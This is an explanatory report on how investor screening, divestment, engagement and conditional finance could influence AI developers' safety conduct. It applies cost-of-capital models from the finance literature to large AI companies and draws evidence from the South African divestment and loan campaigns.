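# Investor Screening, Divestment and the Safety Conduct of AI Developers

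## How investors can influence what a company does

Responsible investing means considering a company's conduct, as well as its expected profit, when deciding whether to invest in it and how to act as an owner. Investors can screen, which means excluding or holding less of companies that fail a stated test, such as having no income from tobacco. They can divest, which means selling their holdings because of what a company does. They can also engage, which means staying invested and pressing management through meetings, letters, proposals and votes. Fund managers usually group the criteria they apply under the label ESG, for environmental, social and governance.

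Campaigners have urged investors to use these tools against companies that did business in apartheid South Africa, tobacco companies and, more recently, fossil fuel producers. Investors can use the same tools to press AI developers to test their models more carefully or give up products that manipulate users. Whether the tools would work on AI developers depends partly on how those companies get their money.

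### New money, old shares and the cost of capital

A company can pay for a factory or a data centre out of past profits, by borrowing, or by issuing new shares. When it issues shares or bonds, it sells them in the primary market and receives the buyers' money. The buyers can later resell them to other investors in the secondary market, such as on a stock exchange, but the company receives nothing from those trades. So when a pension fund sells its oil shares on an exchange, the cash comes from the investor who buys them, not from the oil company.

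The sale can still affect the company if it lowers the share price. If expected profits stay the same, new buyers can then expect a higher yearly return, and the company will have to offer that higher return the next time it issues shares. A company's cost of capital is the average yearly return it must offer its shareholders and lenders, and a new project has to return more than this to be worth doing.

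Suppose a project costs $100 million today and will bring in $8 million a year indefinitely. At a cost of capital of 7.5%, that income is worth $8 million divided by 0.075, or about $107 million, so the company gains by going ahead. If the cost of capital rises by one percentage point (100 basis points) to 8.5%, the income is worth only about $94 million, and the company does better not to go ahead. A rise of only 10 basis points would leave the income worth about $105 million, so the project would still be worth doing. If the project earned $20 million a year, it would be well worth doing after either rise. The effect of some investors refusing to fund a company therefore depends largely on how much they raise its cost of capital and how profitable the objectionable activity is.

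### Four routes from investor to company

Selling or excluding shares relies on the longest chain of causes. Enough investors must refuse the stock that the remaining ones have to hold more of it than they otherwise would, and those investors must demand a lower price for doing so. The lower price must then raise the company's cost of capital enough that it invests less in the harmful activity or changes its conduct to win the lost investors back. The price may barely fall, because investors with no objection may buy the shares at a tiny discount. Even if the cost of capital rises, it rises for all of the company's projects, including the careful ones, and a developer short of money might cut its safety testing before anything else. Excluding a whole industry also gives a company no reason to be better than its rivals, whereas a best-in-class screen, which keeps the industry but favours companies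 that meet an attainable standard, at least gives management a target.

Voting and dialogue depend on the investor keeping the shares. They work only if management is persuaded, or fears losing a vote, and then changes what the company does rather than just how it describes itself. In the United States, a shareholder proposal, which is a resolution that an investor puts to the annual meeting, is usually advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority vote. Director elections, however, are binding. In May 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 put up its own candidates for ExxonMobil's board and won three seats. The very large fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were among those who backed some of its candidates (Prentice and Kerber, 2026, *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group*). Investors cannot win seats this way if founders or a trust hold enough control shares,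 which carry more votes than their economic stake would suggest, to outvote everyone else.

A third option is to refuse a company new money or attach conditions to it. This is open to banks, venture capital funds and buyers of newly issued shares or bonds, whose money would go to the company itself. It requires fewer steps to influence the company than selling shares does. The company must need the money and be unable to get it on similar terms elsewhere, and any conditions must be specific enough for the financier to check and enforce. Competition among financiers weakens this approach, because a company that dislikes one lender's conditions may borrow from another instead.

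Public stigma works without any change in the share price. An investor announces that it will not own a company, and the attention drives away customers and staff, deters recruits, or makes it easier for lawmakers to regulate the company. This may be the most powerful of the four routes in some cases, but it is the hardest to test because the campaigners calling for divestment are generally also lobbying, protesting and talking to journalists.

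*Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the academic literature and found good support for the effect of shareholder engagement, but only partial support for the effect of capital allocation, which includes decisions about where to invest. It found no empirical support for indirect effects such as stigma in the studies available at the time, though those effects may still be real. A later review, *The Impact of Sustainable Investing*, draws on management, finance, sociology and ethics to identify 15 separate mechanisms, which it groups under screening, engagement and "field building" (roughly, changing the norms and institutions around investment). It finds field building mostly among shareholders at the edge of the financial sector.

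### Why investors screen, and what would count as success

Investors who apply the same screen may have different aims. Some do not want to profit from conduct they think wrong, whether or not their absence changes that conduct. Others want to avoid financial risk because they expect lawsuits, regulation or scandal to cost the company money. A third group wants the company to behave differently.

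Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenues, screens companies without aiming to change their conduct. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* reports that finance minister Jens Stoltenberg described two ethical objectives for the fund: to earn returns for present and future generations, and to avoid investing in companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. These objectives came into conflict in 2025, when the fund's Council on Ethics, which recommends exclusions, seemed likely to examine Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft because of their services to the Israeli government. The three made up $103 billion of the fund's $1.9 trillion at the end of June, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. In November parliament voted to pause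 ethical divestment while it rewrote the rules, as Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025) reported. The government set temporary guidelines and gave a committee until 15 October 2026 to report, according to its *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*. Neither objective required Microsoft to change its conduct, and the fund could have fully met the second by selling its stake.

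The financial motive is at least as common. The *Global Sustainable Investment Review 2024* (2025), from the Global Sustainable Investment Alliance (GSIA), an umbrella body for regional associations of sustainable investors, defines ESG integration as the ongoing consideration of ESG factors "with the aim to improve risk-adjusted returns". A survey by US SIF (2025), the alliance's American member, found that 29% of respondents now focus explicitly on factors that demonstrably affect financial results. A manager with this motive succeeds if the portfolio avoids a loss, even if the company does not change its conduct.

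Of the three motives, only the wish to change conduct involves a prediction about the company, so it is the only one that evidence about company behaviour can support or refute. Kölbel and colleagues similarly define investor impact as the change that investors trigger in a company's environmental and social impact. For an AI developer, the change would have to appear in its safety conduct or in a manipulative product. Safety conduct is what the developer does to prevent harm: testing, safeguards, security, incident reporting, and delaying or withholding a model. A manipulative product is one that a company designs to hold attention, foster dependence or steer choices against the user's interest.

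A new policy document or a better ESG rating does not count as success by this standard, since a company can obtain both without its engineers changing how they work. Investors must also trigger the change. If a company was going to add a safeguard anyway, or a new law required it, the investors who had asked for the safeguard did not cause it. If a company sells a harmful business to a less scrupulous owner, the seller's record improves but the harm continues.

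### How much money investors screen

Nobody now publishes a reliable world total for sustainable assets. GSIA used to compile one from surveys, but its latest review had no data on investors' practices from the United States or Europe, which together held about three quarters of the sustainable assets in the previous edition. The review instead used investment funds' legal filings, which the data company Morningstar collects. These filings cover funds worth about $62 trillion but leave out money that pension funds and other large owners manage themselves or place in separate accounts.

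| Fund assets disclosing each approach, US$ billion | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusionary screening | 667 | 2,613 | 8,787 | 12,398 |
| Best-in-class screening | 359 | 1,238 | 2,402 | 3,143 |
| Engagement and stewardship | 245 | 1,305 | 8,732 | 14,832 |
| At least one responsible or sustainable approach | 902 | 3,366 | 11,274 | 16,754 |

The rows overlap because most funds use several approaches at once. Much of the growth probably comes from increased disclosure. The European Union's disclosure rules for sustainable finance took effect in 2021, and the share of European fund assets held by funds reporting at least one approach rose from 20% in 2020 to 72% in 2022. Filings and practice can differ widely. In Japan, investors told GSIA's Japanese member that they applied such approaches to 64% of their assets, but funds holding only 1.5% of Japanese fund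 assets disclosed any.

The $12.4 trillion includes all the assets of a fund that excludes only tobacco, so it also doesn't measure how much money investors withhold from any particular industry. Screening is also concentrated among European funds. American funds that disclose exclusions hold roughly $0.4 trillion, about 1% of the American fund market, although European funds also own American shares.

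US SIF, whose count includes assets held outside funds, found that managers marketed $6.6 trillion of American assets as sustainable or ESG in 2025, or 11% of the market. Stewardship policies, which set out how a manager will use its votes and access to companies, covered $42.7 trillion. At least on paper, far more American money is available for engagement than for screening.

### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

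The best figures on recent flows cover only funds that claim a focus on sustainability in their filings. According to Morningstar's *Global Sustainable Fund Flows* for the end of 2025, investors withdrew a net $84 billion from these funds that year, after adding $38 billion in 2024. It was the first annual outflow since Morningstar began tracking them in 2018. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that ESG funds attracted about $485 billion in 2021, at the height of the boom. Morningstar's analysts blame the 2025 outflow on political hostility in the United States, regulatory uncertainty and poor performance. Only 26% of Morningstar's ESG indexes beat their conventional equivalents in 2025, down from 45% in 2024.

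However, the outflow overstates how much money left screened investing. Much of it came from British institutions that moved from pooled ESG funds into their own ESG accounts, which Morningstar does not track. Because markets rose, the funds still held $3.9 trillion at the end of the year, more than six times their assets in 2018.

Money began to return slowly to sustainable funds in 2026. Morningstar's *Global Sustainable Fund Flows* reported net inflows of $3.5 billion for the first quarter, and ESG Today's *U.S. Sustainable Fund Flows Turn Positive for First Time Since 2022* reported $3.7 billion for the second. Morningstar's *Global Sustainable Fund Flows Stay Positive in Q3 2026* reported $6.5 billion for the third. Together, these inflows recovered about a sixth of what the funds had lost in 2025. Nearly all of the third-quarter money was European. American investors withdrew another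 $2.8 billion that quarter, after one quarter of inflows.

The largest asset managers have pulled back from climate-focused investing further than their clients have. In January 2025, BlackRock left Net Zero Asset Managers, a group whose members had pledged to align their investments with climate targets. Fortune's *BlackRock leaves climate group amid Wall Street exodus* (2025) links the exit to political pressure and a Texas-led lawsuit that accused managers of breaking antitrust law by suppressing coal production. The group suspended its activities the same month. It has since relaunched with softer commitments and more than 250 members, down from a peak of over 325. Net Zero Investor's *Doubling down* notes that State Street joined but BlackRock, Vanguard and Fidelity did not.

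In 2024 State Street left Climate Action 100+, a coalition that presses heavy emitters to cut emissions, and BlackRock withdrew most of its participation. The coalition still has hundreds of signatories, according to ISS's *Climate Action 100+ Trends and Expectations for 2026*. Large asset managers also supported few climate proposals in 2025. Vanguard backed none of the 71 it voted on, BlackRock 3.0% of its 67 and State Street 8.2% of its 73, according to *Divergent Mandates* (2026) in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

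American regulators have also made joint pressure riskier. An investor with more than 5% of a company can report its stake on a short form, Schedule 13G, only if it does not intend to influence control; otherwise it must file the much more demanding Schedule 13D. The three big index managers hold more than 5% of a great many companies and rely on the short form. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, tightened its reading of who qualifies, and BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily cut back their meetings with companies. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the SEC closed a yearlong inquiry into the ExxonMobil vote without charges, but warned that belonging to a group that promotes dissident directors could count against a manager's use of the short form. A month earlier,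 the SEC had said that routine engagement would not trigger the 2025 guidance. An index manager can therefore probably still meet a company privately about its safety practices without losing the short form, but may risk losing it by joining a coordinated campaign to replace the company's directors.

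## What models predict when investors refuse to hold a stock

When an investor sells shares for ethical reasons, somebody else has to own them. Economists who model divestment therefore ask what the new owners need in return for holding more of the stock than they otherwise would, and whether that is enough to affect the company. Jonathan Berk of Stanford and Jules van Binsbergen of Wharton reduced the problem to a short formula and concluded that divestment at present levels does almost nothing. Much of the later debate is about whether the formula's assumptions hold.

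### From a sale to a higher cost of capital

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) starts from the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of share prices in which investors like a high expected return and dislike variance, a measure of how widely returns swing. Each investor picks the portfolio with the highest expected return minus *k* times its variance, where *k* measures dislike of risk. Stocks are clean if they pass the screen and dirty if they fail it. Investors who own a fraction γ of all wealth refuse to hold dirty stocks, while the rest, who own 1 − γ, will hold any stock at the right price.

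Suppose dirty stocks make up a fraction V of the market. If nobody screens, each investor holds a fraction V of their portfolio in them. If investors with a fraction γ of total wealth refuse to hold these stocks, the others must hold the entire supply, so the dirty share of their portfolios rises to V/(1 − γ), an increase of V × γ/(1 − γ). For example, if 27% of the market is dirty and 2% of wealth is screened, a typical remaining investor goes from holding 27 cents of dirty stock per dollar invested to about 27.6 cents.

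That extra half cent adds risk, but the investor can offset most of it by holding slightly less of the clean stocks, because the two groups tend to rise and fall together. Let ρ be the correlation between their returns, which is 1 if they move together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A position in clean stocks can cancel a fraction ρ² of the variance of the dirty ones, which leaves 1 − ρ², or about 13.5% at a correlation of 0.93.

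For bearing this leftover risk, an investor with these preferences requires an additional return of 2*k* × the extra holding × the leftover variance. Nobody can observe *k* directly, but the historical return on shares gives an estimate. In a market without screening, the return that investors require above the safe interest rate, called the market risk premium (MRP), equals 2*k* times the variance of the market. So 2*k* is the MRP divided by that variance. If dirty stocks are about as volatile as the market, the variances cancel and the result is:

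**Rise in cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)**

Strictly speaking, this is the change in the gap between the returns on dirty and clean stocks. Screening also slightly alters how closely each group follows the market, but Berk and van Binsbergen show that this has only a second-order effect.

### The calibration and the index test

Berk and van Binsbergen applied the formula to American stocks, counting those in the FTSE4Good index, which admits companies that meet ESG standards, as clean and the others in the corresponding general index as dirty. The dirty stocks made up 27% of the market by value, and their correlation with the clean ones over five years was 0.93. ESG funds held about 2% of mutual fund assets. With a market risk premium of 6%, the rise in the cost of capital is 6% × 0.27 × 0.0204 × 0.135, or 0.44 basis points.

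They then varied the inputs. Industry groups that promote responsible investing have put the screened share as high as 33%, which raises the result to about 11 basis points. Defining dirty stocks as those that no socially conscious fund holds gives a smaller group, 18% of the market, with a lower correlation of 0.8. With 2% screened, the result is then 0.79 basis points. Combining this narrower definition with the 33% share would give about 19 basis points.

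These results are sensitive to how many investors refuse the *same* stocks, which totals for screened assets do not show. The effect also grows faster than the screened share, because γ/(1 − γ) rises steeply as fewer buyers remain. Even so, Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that socially responsible investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. In *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview about an earlier version of the work, Berk said they would need 86% to move the cost of capital by one percentage point.

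Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in market data. They used the quarterly returns of American stocks from 2002 to 2021 and recorded when each stock joined or left FTSE4Good, accounting separately for changes in the membership of the general index. If screening matters, a stock's price should jump when it joins the ethical index, and its returns should be lower afterward. They found a jump of 0.24%, which they could not distinguish from zero. To convert a price change into a change in the cost of capital, they divide it by the stock's duration, which is roughly the percentage by which the price falls when the required return rises by one percentage point. With a duration of 20, for instance, 0.24% corresponds to 1.2 basis points. The estimated difference in later returns was also close to zero, and was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

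This supports the claim that the ethical index had little effect on prices, but it is weak evidence about larger boycotts. The biggest fund following the index, run by Vanguard, held about $12 billion in 2021, when the American stock market was worth about $50 trillion, so a company that dropped out of the index lost very few of its owners. The argument that a much larger boycott would also fail therefore depends mainly on the formula.

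### The same formula applied to AI companies

*What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) reports that seven companies make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index of shares in developed countries: Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and SpaceXAI. They only roughly represent the AI industry, because Nvidia and Broadcom mainly sell chips and some important developers are missing. But they can be used to show what the formula implies when investors boycott companies that make up such a large share of the index.

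The example below assumes that:

- The MSCI World index represents the whole market, so V is 0.20.
- The market risk premium is 6%, as in the original calibration.
- The seven stocks are together as volatile as the market.
- Every investor who does not screen will trade freely at the right price.
- One of the companies raises $100 billion by issuing shares, and the higher required return applies to all of that money for as long as the boycott lasts.

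The correlation between these stocks and the rest of the market is also an assumption, so the table uses both values from the original calibration. The dollar figures are the extra annual return shareholders would require on the $100 billion.

| Share of wealth refusing the seven stocks | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of 0.93 | 0.3 basis points, $3 million | 1.8 basis points, $18 million | 6.9 basis points, $69 million |
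| Correlation of 0.8 | 0.9 basis points, $9 million | 4.8 basis points, $48 million | 18.5 basis points, $185 million |

At a cost of capital of 7.5%, shareholders would already require $7.5 billion a year on this $100 billion. A boycott by a tenth of all investors would raise that amount by less than 1%, even at the lower correlation. The company would be unlikely to cancel any data centre as a result.

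However, AI shares may well be more volatile than the market, and the effect rises with the square of their relative volatility. If they were 1.5 times as volatile, every number in the table would be 2.25 times as large, and the 30% boycott at a correlation of 0.8 would cost $417 million a year.

Narrowing the target to one company would not necessarily weaken the effect. Other investors would have fewer shares to absorb, but clean stocks hedge a single volatile company less well than they hedge a broad group. For a developer that makes up 2% of the market, is twice as volatile as the market and has a correlation of 0.5 with it, a boycott by a tenth of investors would raise the cost of capital by 4 basis points, about as much as in the boycott of all seven at the lower correlation.

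### If few investors will take the other side

The most serious challenge to these numbers concerns the assumption that other investors trade freely. In standard models, a small change in price is enough to make them buy or sell a lot. Koijen (2022) notes in *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets* that such models would predict a price rise of less than 1% if a sovereign wealth fund bought 10% of the American stock market. In reality, many institutions have mandates that fix how much they hold in shares, and index funds buy whatever is in the index. This makes demand inelastic, which means that investors will not hold much more or less unless the price changes a lot.

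*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimated that a dollar moved into the stock market raises the market's total value by about $5. This estimate doesn't apply directly to screening, because it describes money entering or leaving the stock market altogether, whereas a screening fund usually sells some shares and buys others. One stock is a better substitute for another than shares are for bonds or cash, so prices should move less.

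Van der Beck's *Flow-Driven ESG Returns* (2023) gives a more relevant estimate for switching between shares. He used institutions' trades to measure how readily other investors sell to ESG funds, and found that each dollar flowing into ESG stocks raised their combined value by $0.70. In *Which Investors Matter for Equity Valuations and Expected Returns?* (2023), Koijen, Richmond and Yogo model each type of investor's demand, then find the prices at which investors together would hold all the available shares. They conclude that shifts in demand because of climate concerns could have a large effect on share prices.

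If van der Beck's figure also applies to AI stocks, prices would fall by about 7% if investors with 10% of wealth sold their shares. If the shares paid out 4% of their price a year before the fall, and investors expect payouts to grow at a steady rate, the lower price would raise the payout yield to 4.3% and add 30 basis points to the cost of capital. On $100 billion raised, that is $300 million a year, compared with $18 million to $48 million in the table.

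*The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the gap by adding passive investors to the theory. In its model, green investors gradually drop the 50 most polluting of 500 companies over ten years. Passive investors keep holding the whole index, so only active investors can buy what the green investors sell. Passive funds held 53% of American equity fund assets in 2021, but the share of investors ready to trade may be much smaller than this suggests, because many active managers have to stay close to an index and others rarely trade.

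Cheng and colleagues found that the cost of capital for the most polluting companies rose by only 1 to 2 basis points when green investors were 5% of the market and half of the other investors were active, which is close to the original result. The rise was 18 to 24 basis points when green investors were 15% of the market and only a tenth of the others were active. Doubling the green share to 30% increased the rise to 41 to 49 basis points, with share prices 6% to 12.5% lower.

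The effect in their model depends on the ratio of green investors to active ones. In the AI example, if only a tenth of the investors who do not screen are willing to trade, each of them has to absorb ten times as much, and every figure in the table becomes ten times as large. A boycott by 10% of investors would then add 18 to 48 basis points, which is consistent with the 30 basis points from van der Beck's estimate. A boycott by 30% of investors would add 69 to 185 basis points, or roughly $0.7 billion to $1.9 billion a year.

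Inelastic demand therefore raises the estimates about tenfold. With 2% screened, the effect is still below 10 basis points and unlikely to change what a company builds. With 10% screened, it could matter for projects that were barely worth doing. A project that returns 8% would still be just worth doing if the cost of capital rose from 7.5% to 7.98%. With 30% screened, that project would no longer be worth doing, but one with a large margin would still go ahead.

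Two other results from Cheng and colleagues are relevant to AI. Exclusion lowers the share prices of large companies more, because active investors have to hold a lot of a single stock. When one of the most polluting companies had four times as many shares as in the main case, its price fell by 7.4% to 12.6% instead of 2.8% to 6.3%. The effect is also larger when the excluded companies share a risk of their own. In the model, this is the risk of a sudden move away from fossil fuels, and when that risk was large, the cost of capital rose by 93 to 136 basis points. AI companies plausibly share a risk too, such as weak demand for AI or extensive new regulation.

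That common risk also makes it hard to measure the effect of divestment from returns alone. Even without any green investors, the most polluting stocks in the model earned 42 to 110 basis points more than the cleanest when climate shocks were small. So if a study finds higher returns on tobacco or other shunned stocks, investors' refusal to own them may explain only part of the difference.

The effects may also be smaller than the models predict. A price gap of several percent gives active investors a reason to raise more money, and a company with plenty of cash can buy back its own underpriced shares. The models hold the number of active investors fixed relative to other investors, so they may overstate how long a large discount would last.

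### When a company reforms to win investors back

A boycott could also work by making reform profitable. In *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) modelled companies that can pay to clean up and win back the investors who shunned them. A polluting company's remaining shareholders each bear more risk, which lowers its share price, as in the later work by Berk and van Binsbergen. The company reforms if winning back green investors would raise its share price by more than the cost of cleaning up. Using what they considered reasonable parameters, Heinkel and colleagues found that no company would reform until green investors held more than 20% of funds. They estimated the actual share at no more than 10%.

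This threshold is much lower than Berk and van Binsbergen's 80% because Heinkel and colleagues ask when a boycott would make one specific change worthwhile for the company, which depends on how much that change costs. Berk and van Binsbergen ask when a boycott would significantly raise the cost of capital for everything the company does.

Even a tiny effect on the cost of capital might be enough to persuade a developer to adopt a cheap reform. Consider a developer worth $1 trillion whose shares again have a payout yield of 4%. A rise of 1.8 basis points, the result above for a 10% boycott with a high correlation, would lower its market value by about 0.45%, or $4.5 billion. A lot of safety testing would cost less than that, but holding back a flagship model for six months while competitors released theirs might cost more. This suggests that a boycott is more likely to win an inexpensive safeguard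 than a delay.

But the incentive exists only if managers care about the share price, managers know what they have to do, and investors would come back once they did it. Blanket exclusion rules out the last condition. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) compares blanket exclusion with "tilting", which means holding a company in a harmful industry if it has taken a corrective action. Tilting is the theoretical version of a best-in-class screen.

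Edmans and colleagues model a single company that causes harm and wants to raise money to expand, which would increase both its value and the harm it does. The manager can take a corrective action that reduces the harm but lowers the company's value. Excluding the company is the best way to limit its expansion. Tilting gives the company money to grow but also gives the manager a reason to take the corrective action. They compare this to executive pay, where a bonus that does not depend on performance gives the executive no reason to perform better.

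The choice between exclusion and tilting depends on whether growth or conduct accounts for more of the harm. If a developer's models would be dangerous however carefully it tested them, limiting its growth matters more, and tilting could make things worse. If careful testing would remove most of the danger, rewarding that testing is better. In a 2023 version of the paper by Edmans and colleagues, tilting also became more attractive relative to exclusion when there was an arbitrageur, a trader who buys underpriced shares. The arbitrageur buys what the responsible investor refuses to own, so exclusion does less to limit the company's funding.

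The current version by Edmans and colleagues adds the difficulty that investors can't commit to what they will do later. Suppose an investor promises to buy the shares of any developer that adopts strict safety tests. An investor who is very worried about AI will still consider the company harmful after it adopts them, and will be tempted to stay away. The developer's manager can foresee this, so the promise has no effect. An investor who cares very little would own the shares even without the tests. Reform happens only when the investor's concern is in between. A fund could perhaps reduce the problem by making its investment criterion a public rule that its managers have to follow.

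Managers also need to know that investors can see the reform. In the 2023 version, an investor may not tilt if the public cannot observe the corrective action, even if she can learn about it privately. But if the market sees the reform clearly, the share price also reflects its cost more fully, and a manager who cares about the price has less reason to go ahead. Publishing detailed safety information could therefore weaken the incentive to reform in some cases, although it would make the company's claims easier to check.

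### Selling or voting

Berk and van Binsbergen think divestment fails partly because it transfers votes to people who care less. They recommend buying shares in the offending companies and using the votes. In the Stanford interview, Berk estimated that stocks no ESG fund had ever bought made up about 18% of the total. He argued that responsible investors could gain control of these companies with far less money than a boycott needs, because a stake well short of a majority is often enough to replace management.

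*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) gives a deeper reason to prefer voting. In its model, a company can pay a fixed cost to become clean, or stay dirty and harm society. Cleaning up is worthwhile for society whenever the harm exceeds the cost. Investors, some of whom care about the effect on other people, can respond by selling their shares ("exit") or by voting ("voice").

Suppose a company worth $100 billion could prevent $300 million of harm by spending $100 million. A shareholder with $10,000 of its stock owns a ten-millionth of the company, so the cleanup would cost her $10. If she votes as though her vote will decide the outcome, she weighs that $10 against $300 million of harm to others, and even very slight concern for them is enough for her to vote in favour.

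Selling looks much less attractive to her. Selling her $10,000 of shares will barely affect the price, so the company will probably do the same thing whether or not she sells. She gives up a stock that the boycott has made slightly cheap, and someone less concerned buys her shares. Only a person who cares a great deal would accept this cost for such a small effect.

Broccardo and colleagues find that voting achieves the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are even slightly socially responsible, while selling shares does so only if all investors are significantly responsible. If most investors are entirely selfish, selling works better than voting, because responsible shareholders lose every vote but can still lower the share price a little by selling, though neither method generally achieves the best outcome.

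The result depends on two conditions that often fail in practice. First, a majority vote has to bind the company, which rules out advisory proposals and companies whose founders hold enough control shares to outvote everyone else. Second, the investors with mildly responsible preferences have to decide how their shares are voted. Many people own shares through funds, whose managers vote for them and may have other priorities, as the climate votes of 2025 suggest. The model therefore strongly supports voting at a company with widely held, equal shares and investors who direct their own votes, but it applies much less to a developer whose founders control the board.

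### Paying for better conduct

Investors can also offer money on conditions that ordinary investors would not impose. In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) asked whether a responsible fund can have any impact if profit-seeking money is in perfectly elastic supply, meaning that ordinary investors will provide any amount of funding at the going rate of return. Refusing to fund a company would then have no effect, because someone else would immediately provide the same money on the same terms. This is an even harder test for responsible investors than the one set by Berk and van Binsbergen.

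Oehmke and Opp show that a fund can induce companies to reduce harm only if its mandate lets it accept a worse financial result in exchange for lower social costs. The fund has to compare those costs with what they would be if it did not invest. A fund that demands the full market return offers a company nothing it can't get from other investors, so it cannot persuade the company to do anything costly. Buying shares in a clean company does not help if the company would have been just as clean without the fund's money.

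Berk and van Binsbergen reach a similar conclusion about new investment. They expect refusing to fund profitable projects to have little effect, since others will fund them instead. They expect a much larger effect from funding socially useful projects that would otherwise lose money and so not happen.

For an AI developer, such an offer might be a cheap loan on condition that outside experts test each new model before release. A fund that lent $10 billion at half a percentage point below the market rate would give up $50 million a year, and the developer would save the same amount. The developer would accept if the testing and any resulting delays cost it less than $50 million a year. Otherwise, it would borrow from an ordinary lender and skip the tests.

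## What the South Africa, tobacco and fossil fuel divestment campaigns did

In most of these models, divestment costs a company little unless a large part of the market joins in. The three best-known campaigns offer some evidence on whether this holds in practice and whether companies changed for other reasons, such as stigma or lost bank loans.

### South Africa: the share boycott

Apartheid, which the National Party introduced after it came to power in 1948, gave South Africans different legal rights according to race. Foreign campaigners hoped to end it by cutting the country off from money and trade. Some shareholders proposed resolutions asking American companies to adopt the Sullivan Principles, which required equal treatment of employees in an integrated workplace. Others wanted companies to leave South Africa, and pressed pension funds and universities to sell the shares of those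 that stayed. This could work only if investors persuaded companies to leave and their departure then influenced the government.

Protestant and Catholic churches pledged in 1980 to withdraw $250 million from banks with ties to South Africa. Harvard and Columbia sold shares in 1986 and 1987, and California announced in 1986 that it would gradually sell $11 billion of holdings in companies with South African ties. By the end of 1988, 23 states, 19 counties and 79 cities had taken some economic measure against South Africa, according to Coulibaly's *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*.

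Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, tested whether this pressure affected share prices. In an event study, they compared share returns around announcements of sanctions laws, shareholder pressure and companies' decisions to leave South Africa with the returns expected from the movement of the whole market. If investors had expected the boycott to hurt companies with South African operations, their shares should have fallen as the pressure grew. They found little discernible effect on those companies' share prices or on South Africa's financial markets.

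Teoh and colleagues' explanation is that the companies had little at stake in South Africa. If a company earns 1% of its profits there, losing all of that business should lower its share price by about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. The study is good evidence that the boycott cost American shareholders little, but weak evidence about what a boycott would do to a company whose main business was the target. Teoh and colleagues also found weak evidence that institutions held more of a company's shares after it left South Africa. This fits Heinkel and colleagues' model, in which companies reform to win investors back, although any reward here was evidently small.

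Many companies still left South Africa. Of the 350 to 400 American companies with direct investments there at the start of 1984, seven withdrew that year, 39 in 1985 and 40 in 1986. By mid-1988 only 136 reportedly remained. Since share prices had hardly moved, a higher cost of capital is unlikely to be the reason. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, attributes the departures to reputational risk and a worsening business climate. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) reports that the cosmetics company Revlon gave up its South African operation because customer groups credibly threatened to boycott its products.

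Counting the companies that left South Africa also overstates how much changed. Companies often sold their assets cheaply to local white-owned businesses and kept non-ownership ties so that the operations could continue.

### South Africa: the loss of bank loans

South Africa was much more vulnerable to its lenders. Its foreign debt had reached half of its annual output by 1985, and 72% of that debt was due within a year, up from 49% in 1980 (Hirsch, 1989, *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis*).

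Campaigners may have unintentionally contributed to this weakness. American banks under political pressure at home could keep lending discreetly through short-term loans to other banks, because nobody published those transactions. By August 1985, 85% of American loans to South Africa were short-term, compared with 31% of German ones. But lenders had also become nervous after Mexico defaulted in 1982, and high South African interest rates encouraged local banks to borrow abroad for short periods and lend at home for longer ones.

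On 20 July 1985, after ten months of unrest, the South African government declared a state of emergency in 36 districts. On 31 July news came that Chase Manhattan would not renew its maturing loans to South African borrowers. Other American banks did the same in August, British banks began to withhold new credit, and German and Swiss banks refused to lend in their place. President P. W. Botha then gave a speech that offered no concessions, and the rand fell 20% the next morning. At the start of September the government suspended repayment of $10 billion of the country's $14 billion in debt due within a year.

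Money kept leaving. Coulibaly cites a US government estimate that $10.8 billion flowed out between January 1985 and June 1989, and compares the economy's growth before, during and after the years of isolation:

| Average yearly growth | Eight years before | 1985–1993 | 1994–2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 0.2% | −2.6% | 5.0% |
| Capital per worker | 3.5% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Output per worker | 2.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% |

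During the embargo, investment averaged about a quarter less than if the earlier growth rate had continued, and output averaged 9.5% less. These are probably overestimates of the effect of losing finance, because the earlier period included the gold boom of 1979 and 1980, which the country could not have expected to repeat. Coulibaly also acknowledges that trade sanctions, political instability and global economic shocks could have caused some of the damage.

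Ivo Welch, who co-wrote the event study, told the Daily Bruin (2014), UCLA's student newspaper, that even the worldwide embargo "still seemed to have zero effect economically". He was referring to indicators such as the Johannesburg stock exchange. But share prices don't always track investment. South Africa restricted moving capital out of the country, which left local savers with fewer alternatives to local shares and may have supported share prices even as companies built less.

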